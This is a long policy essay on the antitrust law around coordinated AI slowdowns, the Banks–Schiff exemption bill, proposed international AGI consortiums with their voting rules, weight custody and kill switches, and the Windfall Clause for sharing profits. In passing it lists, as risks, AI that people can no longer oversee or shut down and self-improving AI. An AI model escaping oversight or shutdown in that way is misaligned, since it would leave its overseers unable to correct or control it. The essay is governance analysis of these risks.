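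The companies have been more cautious than this. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its members took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it at all. The article attributes much of this caution to antitrust law, but accepts that commercial and personal rivalries may also contribute. Its writers helped develop the idea for a bill on the subject.

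A shared safety test is probably lawful too, as long as each company decides for itself what to do about a bad result. But companies might design the test to exclude a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its model electrical code. The Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied. AI companies might similarly choose a test that open-weight models always fail, even when they are no more dangerous than closed ones. And if the companies agree that nobody may release a model that fails, their agreement starts to limit output.

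A cap on how fast capabilities improve is the most doubtful of the three. Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk depends on the design. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger has been dealt with.

- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement.
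- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the developers promise each other to pause, they risk automatic condemnation.

The features that would make a cap work, such as firm promises, outside checks and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement. A court might still choose the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so in a 1984 case about limits on televised college football because sports teams can't compete without agreeing on some things, though it still found the limits illegal.

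### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to exempt some of these agreements. The announcement, the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), is much broader. It would let companies share information about certain AI risks and agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks.

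The risks listed in the bill include theft by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with making weapons of mass destruction, serious damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. They also include AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers. Companies could therefore probably use the bill to cap how fast AI capabilities improve, if they could connect the cap to a listed risk.

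The companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, and no more than an insubstantial part of what they did could serve any other purpose. If sued, they would have to prove this. Before agreeing to a delay, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that seemed likely to increase AI security risks overall.

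These are real safeguards, but the bill has gaps. Companies would have to notify the government but not wait for its approval. The notice would stay secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn why a product was late. The explicit ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts applies only to sharing information, although the sponsors' announcement describes it as covering everything. The exemption also has no expiry date.

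For example, two leading developers could agree to delay selling their best models, saying they wanted to prevent Chinese distillation, while both kept using the models internally to build better ones. Everyone else would fall further behind. A court might decide that the agreement had a commercial purpose, but first somebody outside the companies would have to find out about it.

The bill could also be too strict for a careful developer to rely on. Almost any slowdown has some commercial benefit for somebody, and a judge might take an executive's email welcoming that benefit as evidence that safety wasn't the exclusive purpose. So a cautious lawyer could advise against a slowdown that the bill's supporters would want to protect.

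Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and a policy analyst at the conservative Heritage Foundation support the bill. The most surprising supporter is probably Gail Slater, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, because antitrust enforcers usually dislike exemptions. She thinks the bill is well crafted to limit the risk to competition, though in her statement she discusses sharing information and defending against foreign adversaries, not slowing down AI.

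### The dispute in Washington

In September, Amodei wrote that some of the coordination needed to pace AI was "legally challenging" and would need government support. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan.

Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He didn't name Anthropic, and said that he was giving his personal opinion and that President Trump would set the policy. Two Republican senators also criticised the idea of an exemption that day, according to Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*.

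Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because regulation can burden smaller rivals while an exemption lets the leaders stop competing with each other. But a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might also ask for both, since it couldn't know which would come first.

OpenAI has said that it doesn't need an exemption. According to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), OpenAI's representatives also told reporters that the company had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development. Talking about a pause isn't illegal in itself. But if all three companies then slowed down at the same time, a plaintiff could use the talks as evidence of a secret agreement.

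By October, the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. (Investors call anything that protects a company from competitors a moat.) Law360 reports that the companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Someone could oppose that exemption and still support a narrower bill.

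The administration also liked the market as it was. In March, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had called it a blessing to have at least five frontier labs overtaking each other (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says*, 2026). An agreed slowdown would interrupt that competition. Trump has dismissed talk of AI endangering humanity as a hoax, and if he is right, a slowdown has drawbacks and no benefits. Much of the dispute is therefore about how dangerous AI is, which better antitrust drafting can't settle.

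Congress hasn't passed an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but they apparently lost it in later negotiations. The defence bill still hadn't passed in mid-November, when *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, by former Republican congressman Tiahrt (2026), urged Congress to keep new AI chip export controls out of it. The Banks–Schiff bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and PolicyRisk (2026), a site that tracks legislation, lists no recorded votes on it. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

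### Other ways to cooperate

Developers might not need a new law for most kinds of cooperation. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law gives them more room than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests.

The agencies could publish guidance on which safety agreements they consider lawful. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024, and from February to April 2026 they took public comments on possible new ones. According to Just Security, several contributors wanted guidance on AI security, including Abbott (2026) in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. Guidance would reassure companies that the federal government wouldn't sue, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states.

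Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask for a letter saying whether the agency would object. These letters often take months, which is a long time when AI improves so quickly. The agencies could promise to answer urgent safety questions within, say, two weeks.

A standards body could run the common test. It would need to let small companies and independent scientists vote, so that the leaders couldn't control the result as the steel companies did. Developers can also avoid much of the legal risk by publishing their safety work for everyone, although open tools can't make a rival slow down. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and others formed an alliance in July to build and share such tools.

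The government could lead the agreement itself. The Defense Production Act lets the president invite competitors to draw up a voluntary agreement in response to a threat to national defence, and protects them from antitrust claims if they follow it. An official chairs the meetings, antitrust enforcers attend, and the agreement expires after at most five years. The government used this power during the Covid pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies. Using it to slow down AI would be much more controversial, and a president who thinks the danger is a hoax is unlikely to try. Informal encouragement isn't enough, because an official's approval doesn't make an illegal agreement legal. The White House Accord therefore doesn't protect companies if their regular meetings on safety standards break antitrust law.

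Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds, because companies that obey the law aren't conspiring. Amodei's November proposals for federal legislation, which include a speed limit, move in this direction. Developers can already lobby together for such a law, because the courts protect joint appeals to the government even when the companies hope to gain from them.

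Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks to use until Washington has what they consider real leadership. They are right that talks needn't wait for Congress. That structure can keep the talks on safety and create a record of them, but it can't make a binding cap lawful.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts this question in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be useful. One pointed to "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Another thought that judges and antitrust agencies should not weigh safety against competition, because they lack the expertise and would then have to consider every other social goal too.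 The same expert preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law.

At least one expert was open to an antitrust exemption, and argued that explicit coordination without an exemption or clear guidance would start a "slippery slope". Another wanted the government to regulate dangerous models in advance, since developers had shown they wouldn't make AI safe by themselves.

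The majority's answer works well for sharing information about threats and running a common test, which are probably lawful already, but not for a binding cap. The agencies can promise not to sue over a cap, but they can't make it legal or stop anyone else from suing. A legislator who thinks developers must slow down together will need either an antitrust exemption or a law that orders them to slow down.

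### Who gains when everyone slows down

Critics who accuse the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture have a strong argument, because a slowdown could help those companies even if their safety concerns are sincere. Suppose the second developer is three months behind the leader, and every developer agrees to work at half speed. The second developer then needs six months to match the leader's current model, so the slowdown has doubled the lead. The leader can also sell its best model for longer before anyone matches it, while spending less on the next one.

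If the agreement slowed the leader to half speed and let the second developer continue at full speed, the gap would close in six months. Amodei says he wants a similar arrangement. In an August post preserved by The Code/X Archive, he writes that Anthropic would slow only the most capable models and leave developers who are behind free to catch up. He also points out that Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies. This position is a good answer to the charge of capture if Anthropic keeps to it.

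But some of Anthropic's statements suggest the opposite. In an essay on self-improving AI, quoted by Felstead, it warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up". In his September essay, Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". These positions are hard to reconcile, because the leader loses its commercial advantage if a slowdown lets rivals catch up, and a slowdown that keeps rivals behind is the kind that Ferguson suspects.

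Some of the evidence for bad motives is weak. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor Gavin Baker had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker's account is second-hand, and Amodei wrote a long post in response. The timing of the companies' warnings is a better reason for suspicion. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were presenting themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed investors to buy their shares. That doesn't make the warnings false. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues for regulation without leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the timing supports that view.

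The terms a company accepts are better evidence of its motives than its public statements. A developer that mainly wants safety should be willing to lose some of its lead, name the danger that justifies the delay, and resume when independent evaluators say the danger has passed. It should also limit its internal research as well as its sales, and support a compulsory rule written by someone else, even one stricter than its own proposal. Anthropic's decision to delay its own training without waiting for its rivals counts in its favour.

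If prices stop falling during a slowdown and profits rise, but the companies spend no more on safety, the commercial explanation becomes much more likely. A regulator could collect these figures before the slowdown starts to have a baseline.

A cap that applied only to the most capable models could help small developers by giving them time to catch up, but other parts of an agreement could hurt them. Just Security suggests that American companies might need to coordinate limited releases to trusted partners, so that Chinese companies couldn't distil whichever model was easiest to reach. The same restriction would stop an American startup from building on the best models unless it was one of those partners. No startups belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they might have little influence over which partners are chosen.

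Open-weight developers could not meet some safety terms, such as monitoring every user or withdrawing a dangerous model. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, this may be a good reason not to publish the weights. But applying the same terms to a much weaker model would mainly remove a cheap competitor. Any limit should therefore depend on what a model can do and exempt models well behind the frontier.

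### Terms for a narrow exemption

Congress could write an exemption that allows a real slowdown but gives the leading developers few chances to abuse it. Its main terms might be these.

| Term | Abuse it blocks |
|---|---|
| **Scope.** Developers may agree to limit the training, internal use or release of their most capable models, in response to a specific danger that they name in writing. They must resume when independent evaluators find that the danger has passed. | Leaders use a general fear of AI to avoid competing, restrain weaker rivals, or stop selling their best models while still using them for research. |
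| **Open membership.** Any developer of such models may join on the same terms. Members may not punish a company that stays out. | A few leaders form a club and cut off competitors' customers, chips or investors. |
| **No commercial talk.** Members may not discuss prices, customers, pay, hiring or sales plans. | A safety meeting becomes a way to fix prices, share out customers or hold down researchers' wages. |
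| **Government presence.** An official from an agency that doesn't buy AI attends every meeting and keeps a full record. The agreement starts only after antitrust enforcers have had 14 days to challenge it in court. | Members make side deals, or present the government with an agreement already in force. |
| **Public record.** The public can read the agreement, its reasons and the names of its members from the day it starts. A judge must approve any secret part. | Companies and officials hide a deal that favours one developer, or blame safety for an ordinary product delay. |
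| **Expiry.** Each agreement ends after six months unless the members justify it again with new evidence. The exemption itself ends after three years. | An emergency measure becomes a permanent cartel. |

Members would have to prove that they had followed these terms, but not that they had no commercial motive. The Banks–Schiff bill relies heavily on judging motives because it puts few limits on the agreement itself. With stricter limits, a company could benefit a little from a slowdown without losing its protection, and its lawyers could tell in advance whether a plan was legal.

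With an expiry date, the AI exemption could lapse in the middle of a slowdown for reasons unrelated to its merits. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks also has an expiry date, and ArcaMax reports that political objections to a government cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal. Congress should therefore let any agreement already in force when the exemption expires run to its own end date.

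An American exemption also wouldn't protect developers from other countries' competition laws. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. American AI companies sell their models in Europe, so they would need to ask for the Commission's view before agreeing to slow down.

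## Designing a consortium that its members can control

Under an agreement to slow down, AI developers remain rivals, and each has something to gain by cheating. Governments and companies could go further and put frontier development into a consortium that they govern jointly. If the consortium stayed well ahead of everyone outside it, it could go slowly without being overtaken, and no single member would control what it built. But joint governance can mean anything from giving each member an equal vote to merely telling members what has been decided, so how much control they have depends heavily on the details of the design.

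### Three designs

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest design. One international body would do all the world's advanced AI training at a secure site cut off from the internet, and member countries would ban everyone else from training large models. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to rebuild their abilities in systems that researchers can understand and keep within limits. It would move on to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe, and if it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Narrow AI, such as software that reads medical scans, could continue elsewhere. *Taking control* (2023) proposes the same body alongside a global cap on computing power, so that the consortium wouldn't have to race.

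In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield describes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which would grow in five phases.

1. The members agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They train one frontier model, with thorough safety testing throughout.
3. If that goes well, they build a bigger computing cluster for each new generation, every one to two years.
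4. Chipmakers sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Private developers can join it, build on its models or train smaller ones.
5. The partnership lets adversaries verify what it is doing, but doesn't admit them.

Belfield accepts that the fourth phase could take the frontier "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its proposal partly on Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964. Nine countries would found the project and hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to develop AGI and eventually superintelligence. Forethought is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, but prefers a concrete plan that people can criticise. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, the author reports having become more hesitant about the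 whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

| | MAGIC | Allied partnership | Forethought's project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country, perhaps led by the US and China | The US, democratic allies and companies | Nine founding countries; others can buy in |
| Votes | No stated rule | The US decides after consulting the others | By share of ownership; the US has 52% |
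| Money | Member states | Governments, companies and investors, one cluster at a time | Owners pay in proportion to their shares |
| Model weights | A secure site in a neutral country | A secure site in the US; members may get licensed copies | Encrypted, with a piece for each founder |
| Rivals outside | Illegal above a computing limit | Last in line for the best chips | Need approval above a computing limit |
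| End | No date | Members can stop before each new cluster | New terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 |

Looser ideas include the "CERN for AI" that Brundage describes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Named after Europe's particle physics laboratory, it would pool the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian project.

### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat owned the first global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the system alone. The likely alternative to Intelsat was a private monopoly run by AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, which had little reason to serve poor countries. The US government wanted to reach those countries and win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing a system on everyone would have undermined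 that victory. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries began signing an interim agreement, which took effect on 20 August 1964, according to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

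Intelsat's members invested money and received a return on it, and their votes depended on how much they were likely to use the system. Intelsat estimated likely use from international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. New members could never hold more than 17% combined, and the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

The allies still had some power. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay a launch but not block it permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

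The Europeans accepted a weak position in return for a promise to renegotiate, because everyone expected America's technological lead to shrink. The permanent agreement, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), took effect in February 1973 and capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the system. COMSAT had handed over management by 1979. Poor countries also joined, and according to United Nations records, communist Vietnam chose to keep its membership in 1978, three years after its war with the United States ended.

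Intelsat also kept rivals out for a while. The goal of its interim agreement was a single global system, and from 1965 the US government refused to launch competing communications satellites. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979. The Soviet Union's alternative, Intersputnik, stayed small. But the 1973 agreement included a procedure for setting up separate systems, President Reagan let American companies compete in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988.

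Competition forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries. Its rules against price discrimination meant that poor countries got the same cuts, and after the Cold War, rich members saw little reason to keep supporting this. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, survived, and its *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) describes how members voted in 2007 to protect orbital positions they regard as a common heritage. An AI consortium could likewise give its public duties to a separate body that would outlast a sale.

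### Where the comparison with AI fails

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes give its allies a real vote and later give up its majority. But the United States agreed to this when it expected its lead to shrink anyway. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading member might expect its lead to grow, which would give it much less reason to renegotiate.

We also can't learn from Intelsat whether an AI consortium would be careful. Its members wanted satellites in orbit as soon as possible, and achieved global coverage within five years. They never had to decide whether to stop, because making satellites more capable carried no risk of catastrophe.

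AI is also harder to keep inside an organisation than satellites are, because a thief can copy a model's weights. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspects that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might rule out such a project.

Intelsat could be mostly commercial because armed forces had their own satellite systems. Even so, American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military programmes. Members of an AI consortium would have to share something much closer to a weapon, because the same model might both write software and plan a cyberattack.

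The balance of power is also different. In the 1960s, governments did much of the satellite research and controlled every rocket, while private companies now own nearly all the AI chips. But the United States depends more on its allies than it did then. Advanced chip factories need machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. Allies could therefore ask for better terms than Europe got in 1964, although this might prolong the negotiations.

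### Choosing the members

Forethought would start with the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and add the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany for their role in making chips. It would leave Taiwan out of the founding group, despite Taiwan's importance to chipmaking, to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan and China could both buy shares under this plan. Belfield would include Taiwan from the start and exclude China because of the risk of espionage.

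MAGIC would be open to every country, but Hausenloy and colleagues admit that inclusion conflicts with security. As a compromise, they propose that many countries enforce the ban and benefit from the research, while only carefully vetted scientists from some of them see the most advanced work.

A small group is quicker to assemble and harder to spy on. Its members' influence over the United States depends on what they can withhold. Allies could threaten to stop supplying chipmaking equipment, or to build their own AGI, as European countries set up Airbus to compete with Boeing. Belfield doubts the second threat is very credible, because the Asian allies rely on the United States for their defence. Forethought suggests that the other countries form a coalition before they approach Washington. European countries likewise negotiated over Intelsat as a bloc.

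### Counting the votes

Suppose five countries own a project and vote according to their shares. The table shows who can pass or block a decision under three rules, first when no country dominates and then when country A's share rises to 52% and the others' shares shrink in proportion.

| Rule | A 30%, B 25%, C 20%, D 15%, E 10% | A 52%, B 17%, C 14%, D 10%, E 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | A and B can pass a decision, as can most groups of three. Nobody can block one alone. | A can pass or block anything alone. |
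| Two-thirds of votes | A and B can pass a decision with C or D, as can any four members. Any pair can block one, except C and E or D and E. | A can pass a decision with B, or with any two of the others. A can block alone. Otherwise it takes B and two more. |
| Two-thirds of votes and at least four members | Any four can pass a decision. Any two can block one. | A and any three others can pass a decision. A can block alone, and so can any two others. |

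Under a simple majority rule, A dominates the vote and can decide alone, so the other members can only advise. The two-thirds rule forces A to find partners, but it can choose those that ask for the least in return. C has twice as many votes as E but no more influence, because A can replace either of them with the other. Also requiring four members to agree gives small countries much more protection. No rule in the table lets the others pass anything that A opposes.

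If A's share rose above two-thirds, it could pass anything alone under the second rule. This could easily happen in Forethought's project. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Another 10% would go to outside countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale to countries and companies. If all the shares carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7% for a major decision, slightly more than it needed at Intelsat. But companies' shares carry no votes, and it is unclear whether outside countries could vote with theirs. If only the founders could vote on the first day, the United States would have 52 votes out of 67, or 78%.

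Forethought's main proposal deals with this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree. Its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. As worded, the treaty might let the United States choose the AI's values, release its weights and amend the treaty without the support of a single ally. Anyone negotiating such a treaty should work out the voting percentages for the first day as well as for the finished project.

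The default when a vote fails also matters. A dominant member can keep a dangerous training run going by voting no if pausing needs two-thirds, but its no vote stops the run if continuing needs two-thirds. Forethought's list of major decisions includes deploying a model but not starting or stopping a training run. The United States could apparently decide those alone, unless the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, required otherwise. A safer rule would require a supermajority before each large run and let any two members order a short pause.

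Belfield expects the United States to reject formal votes for its allies, because it could be outvoted or deadlocked. Allies would rely on "voice" and "exit", meaning they could object and, if ignored, leave. An American order in June 2026 shows why they might want more. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic had to pull both models. Fortune (2026) reports that the suspension lasted several weeks. An ally whose hospitals or banks had depended on the models would have had no vote on the order.

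### Paying for it

Members who supply the money can refuse to supply more. Belfield's partnership would need new funds for each cluster, so its members would have a chance to object every year or two. Forethought's proposal to sell shares in stages to pay for successive training runs could work similarly. This check disappears once the project earns enough to fund itself, unless the treaty requires that revenue go to the members first and that managers ask them for a budget.

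Cost is also the best reason for the United States to want partners. Belfield thinks frontier clusters may cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He rejects nationalisation because buying the companies would cost trillions and seizing them would cause a legal fight. A partnership that let companies profit could use their money and staff with their consent.

Forethought wants training runs three or even ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that the project is far enough ahead to pause for months at a time. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for being able to pause. The plan is a gamble, because if the members then found a reason not to pause, they would have made AI more dangerous by working together.

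### Who holds the model and the switches

A country that loses a vote could ignore the result if it has the model in its own data centre. Forethought therefore proposes encrypting the weights and dividing control of them among the founders, for example with Shamir's secret sharing. The simplest version uses a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through any one point, so a single point reveals nothing, but any two people can combine their points to draw the line and read off the secret. A more complicated curve can require six points. Each of the nine founders would get one, and any six could recover the key that unlocks the weights.

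This would protect a stored model well. A running model is harder to protect because the chips have to use the unlocked weights, and whoever controls the building might be able to copy them. Any six allies could also unlock the model without the United States, and the US government would probably want to change that.

Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, and the United States might try to seize it after creating AGI. Leaders of every founding country would therefore have access to kill switches in the data centres, so that each founder could stop the project alone, or threaten to. Forethought suspects that the United States wouldn't accept this, and offers a milder version in which each country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. But if the allies owned half the chips and destroyed them, the United States would still have the other half. In Gan's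 model, losing half the computing power for research causes only a short delay.

Belfield would keep the computers in the United States, protected by US security agencies. Members could use the models remotely, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies. A copy would let an ally keep using a model if a dispute ended its remote access, but would also give thieves another target. Belfield compares the copies to enriched uranium that a central plant sends to power stations, where inspectors check that nobody diverts it.

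MAGIC would avoid the problem of an American host by being based in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would allow more than one approach to safety but would be harder to secure.

### What outsiders may do

A consortium keeps its lead partly by holding others back. MAGIC's suggested limit for everyone else was 10²⁴ floating point operations, the basic calculations a computer does in training. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, so even in 2023 the limit was a twentieth of what an existing model had used. Cloud computing companies would enforce the limit, and members would refuse to export advanced chips to countries that didn't sign.

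Forethought's limit is 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. Members could exceed it with the project's approval if inspectors verified that the new model couldn't automate much AI research. Non-member countries would also have to respect the limit or lose all trade in AI and the products it makes. Those that complied would get access to models, promises to respect their sovereignty and a share of the profits.

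Both limits will become less reliable as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower theirs over time, but a lower limit would affect a larger number of ordinary researchers. Belfield's partnership doesn't need a ban because it would buy the best chips before anyone else could, though a rival with older chips and a very good idea could still surprise it.

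### How the project ends

Intelsat's founders agreed quickly because they left the hardest questions for later. Forethought copies this approach by proposing a temporary treaty, with permanent terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought hopes people will design better institutions with the help of advanced AI.

But five years after AGI may be far too late. By then the United States would have held a majority throughout the most dangerous period, and might no longer need Dutch machines or British scientists. The draft also has no fallback if the members can't agree. It would be safer to renegotiate before AGI, perhaps when AI first does most of the project's research, and to have the American majority lapse if the talks fail.

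Members could easily end Belfield's partnership at the pilot stage. Ending it after the fourth phase would be much harder, because the private developers that could have replaced it would have lost their best chips and probably many of their staff. Members should decide before the fourth phase how they would divide the weights, chips and researchers if they separated.

### The main objections

A consortium might create the greatest concentration of power of all. It would have no close rival, might control the supply of chips, and would belong to the governments that should be regulating it. Forethought replies that democratic members would restrain each other. In a survey it cites, 64% of people across 24 countries thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, but only 31% did in the countries most likely to join. That is still almost a third, and a survey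 doesn't show how presidents would behave with superintelligence. The reply works only if the other governments can block decisions, so it supports Forethought's two-part voting rule much better than Belfield's consultations. It also doesn't cover a case where the members' leaders side with each other against their own citizens. Belfield wants oversight by Congress and the courts for this reason, and the other members' parliaments would need similar powers.

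Consortiums are also slow. Intelsat took two years from the American law to the first agreement, which Forethought considers quick. At the current pace of AI progress, the length of tasks that models can do would grow about a hundredfold in that time. Forethought proposes preparing a treaty now, in case a crisis suddenly makes governments willing to sign one. That seems sensible even for people who hope never to use it. Slow decisions would do less harm once the project had a large lead, provided a few members could still order a pause quickly.

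Members might leave, taking their experts and what they had learned. A treaty can bar a departing country from taking the model weights and bar the remaining members from selling it chips. But harsh penalties would make the threat of leaving useless as a check on the dominant member. The United States would be the most dangerous member to lose, because it could keep half the computers and most of the companies. No voting rule can prevent it from leaving, so the allies' best protection is to make sure the project keeps needing something only they can provide.

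Excluded countries may see the consortium as a threat, even if it is democratic internally. Belfield argues that a joint project would worry them less than an American one, because secretly persuading several allies to join a surprise attack would be hard. The project could also share its schedule of training runs and some test results with them. This might not reassure China much while the same countries were keeping it from buying the best chips. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that OpenAI would support a US-led governance body with China as a member, but such a body would set rules for AI developers and wouldn't own a model.

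Barnett and Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that building superintelligence soon is too dangerous for anyone to attempt. They think a US national project would carry a high risk of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, and they prefer an internationally coordinated halt. A consortium of allies would reduce some of those risks, but many would remain if it were racing China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition that would restrict AI instead of building it. The United States and China would run its executive council, and both would have to agree to any new policy. Its members would have no superintelligence to fight over or misuse. But unlike a consortium of allies, the coalition couldn't start without China's consent.

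## Committing to share the gains

Most of the world will never belong to an AI consortium or own shares in a frontier developer. Developers and governments could still make a benefit-sharing commitment, which is a promise to give everyone some of the money, access or computing power that advanced AI brings. They would make it before the gains arrive, because a company is more willing to give up large profits that it doesn't yet expect to earn.

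### Four things to share

A developer could share money, ownership, access to its models, or computing power. Each affects a different part of its power.

| What outsiders get | Power it can reduce | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The company's wealth, and some of the political influence that wealth buys | Control of the model, and customers' dependence on it |
| Ownership | The same, plus control of the board if the shares carry enough votes | Market power, since the public would now profit from high prices |
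| Access to models | The leader's freedom to choose who may use the best AI | The leader's ability to change the model or switch it off |
| Computing power | Other countries' and scientists' dependence on the leader's data centres | The leader's better models and methods |

Only sharing access and computing power would do much to limit coercive power, because a legislature or another country could then defend itself with its own AI. Money is the easiest to divide and the least threatening to a leader, which may be why the best-known proposal starts with money.

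### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if AI made them richer than almost any company in history. A company would owe nothing until its annual pre-tax profits reached 0.1% of the world's economic output. Above that, it would owe a rising share of each further slice of profit, as people do with income tax. Organisations called distributors would spend the money for the benefit of humanity.

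O'Keefe and colleagues offer their rates only as an illustration. The table applies them to $120 trillion a year, roughly current world output.

| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Rate | Company earning 1% ($1.2 trillion) | Company earning 2% ($2.4 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 1% × $1.08 trillion = $10.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | None | 20% × $1.2 trillion = $240 billion |
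| Above 10% | 50% | None | None |
| **Total owed** | | **$10.8 billion, or 0.9% of profits** | **$250.8 billion, or about 10% of profits** |

When profits double, the donation grows 23-fold, because nearly all of it comes from profits in the 20% bracket. But $250.8 billion shared equally among everyone alive would be only about $30 each per year. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a body that would hold such money for all of humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest first. The same sum would give the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day about $310 each per year, which would make a big difference to them.

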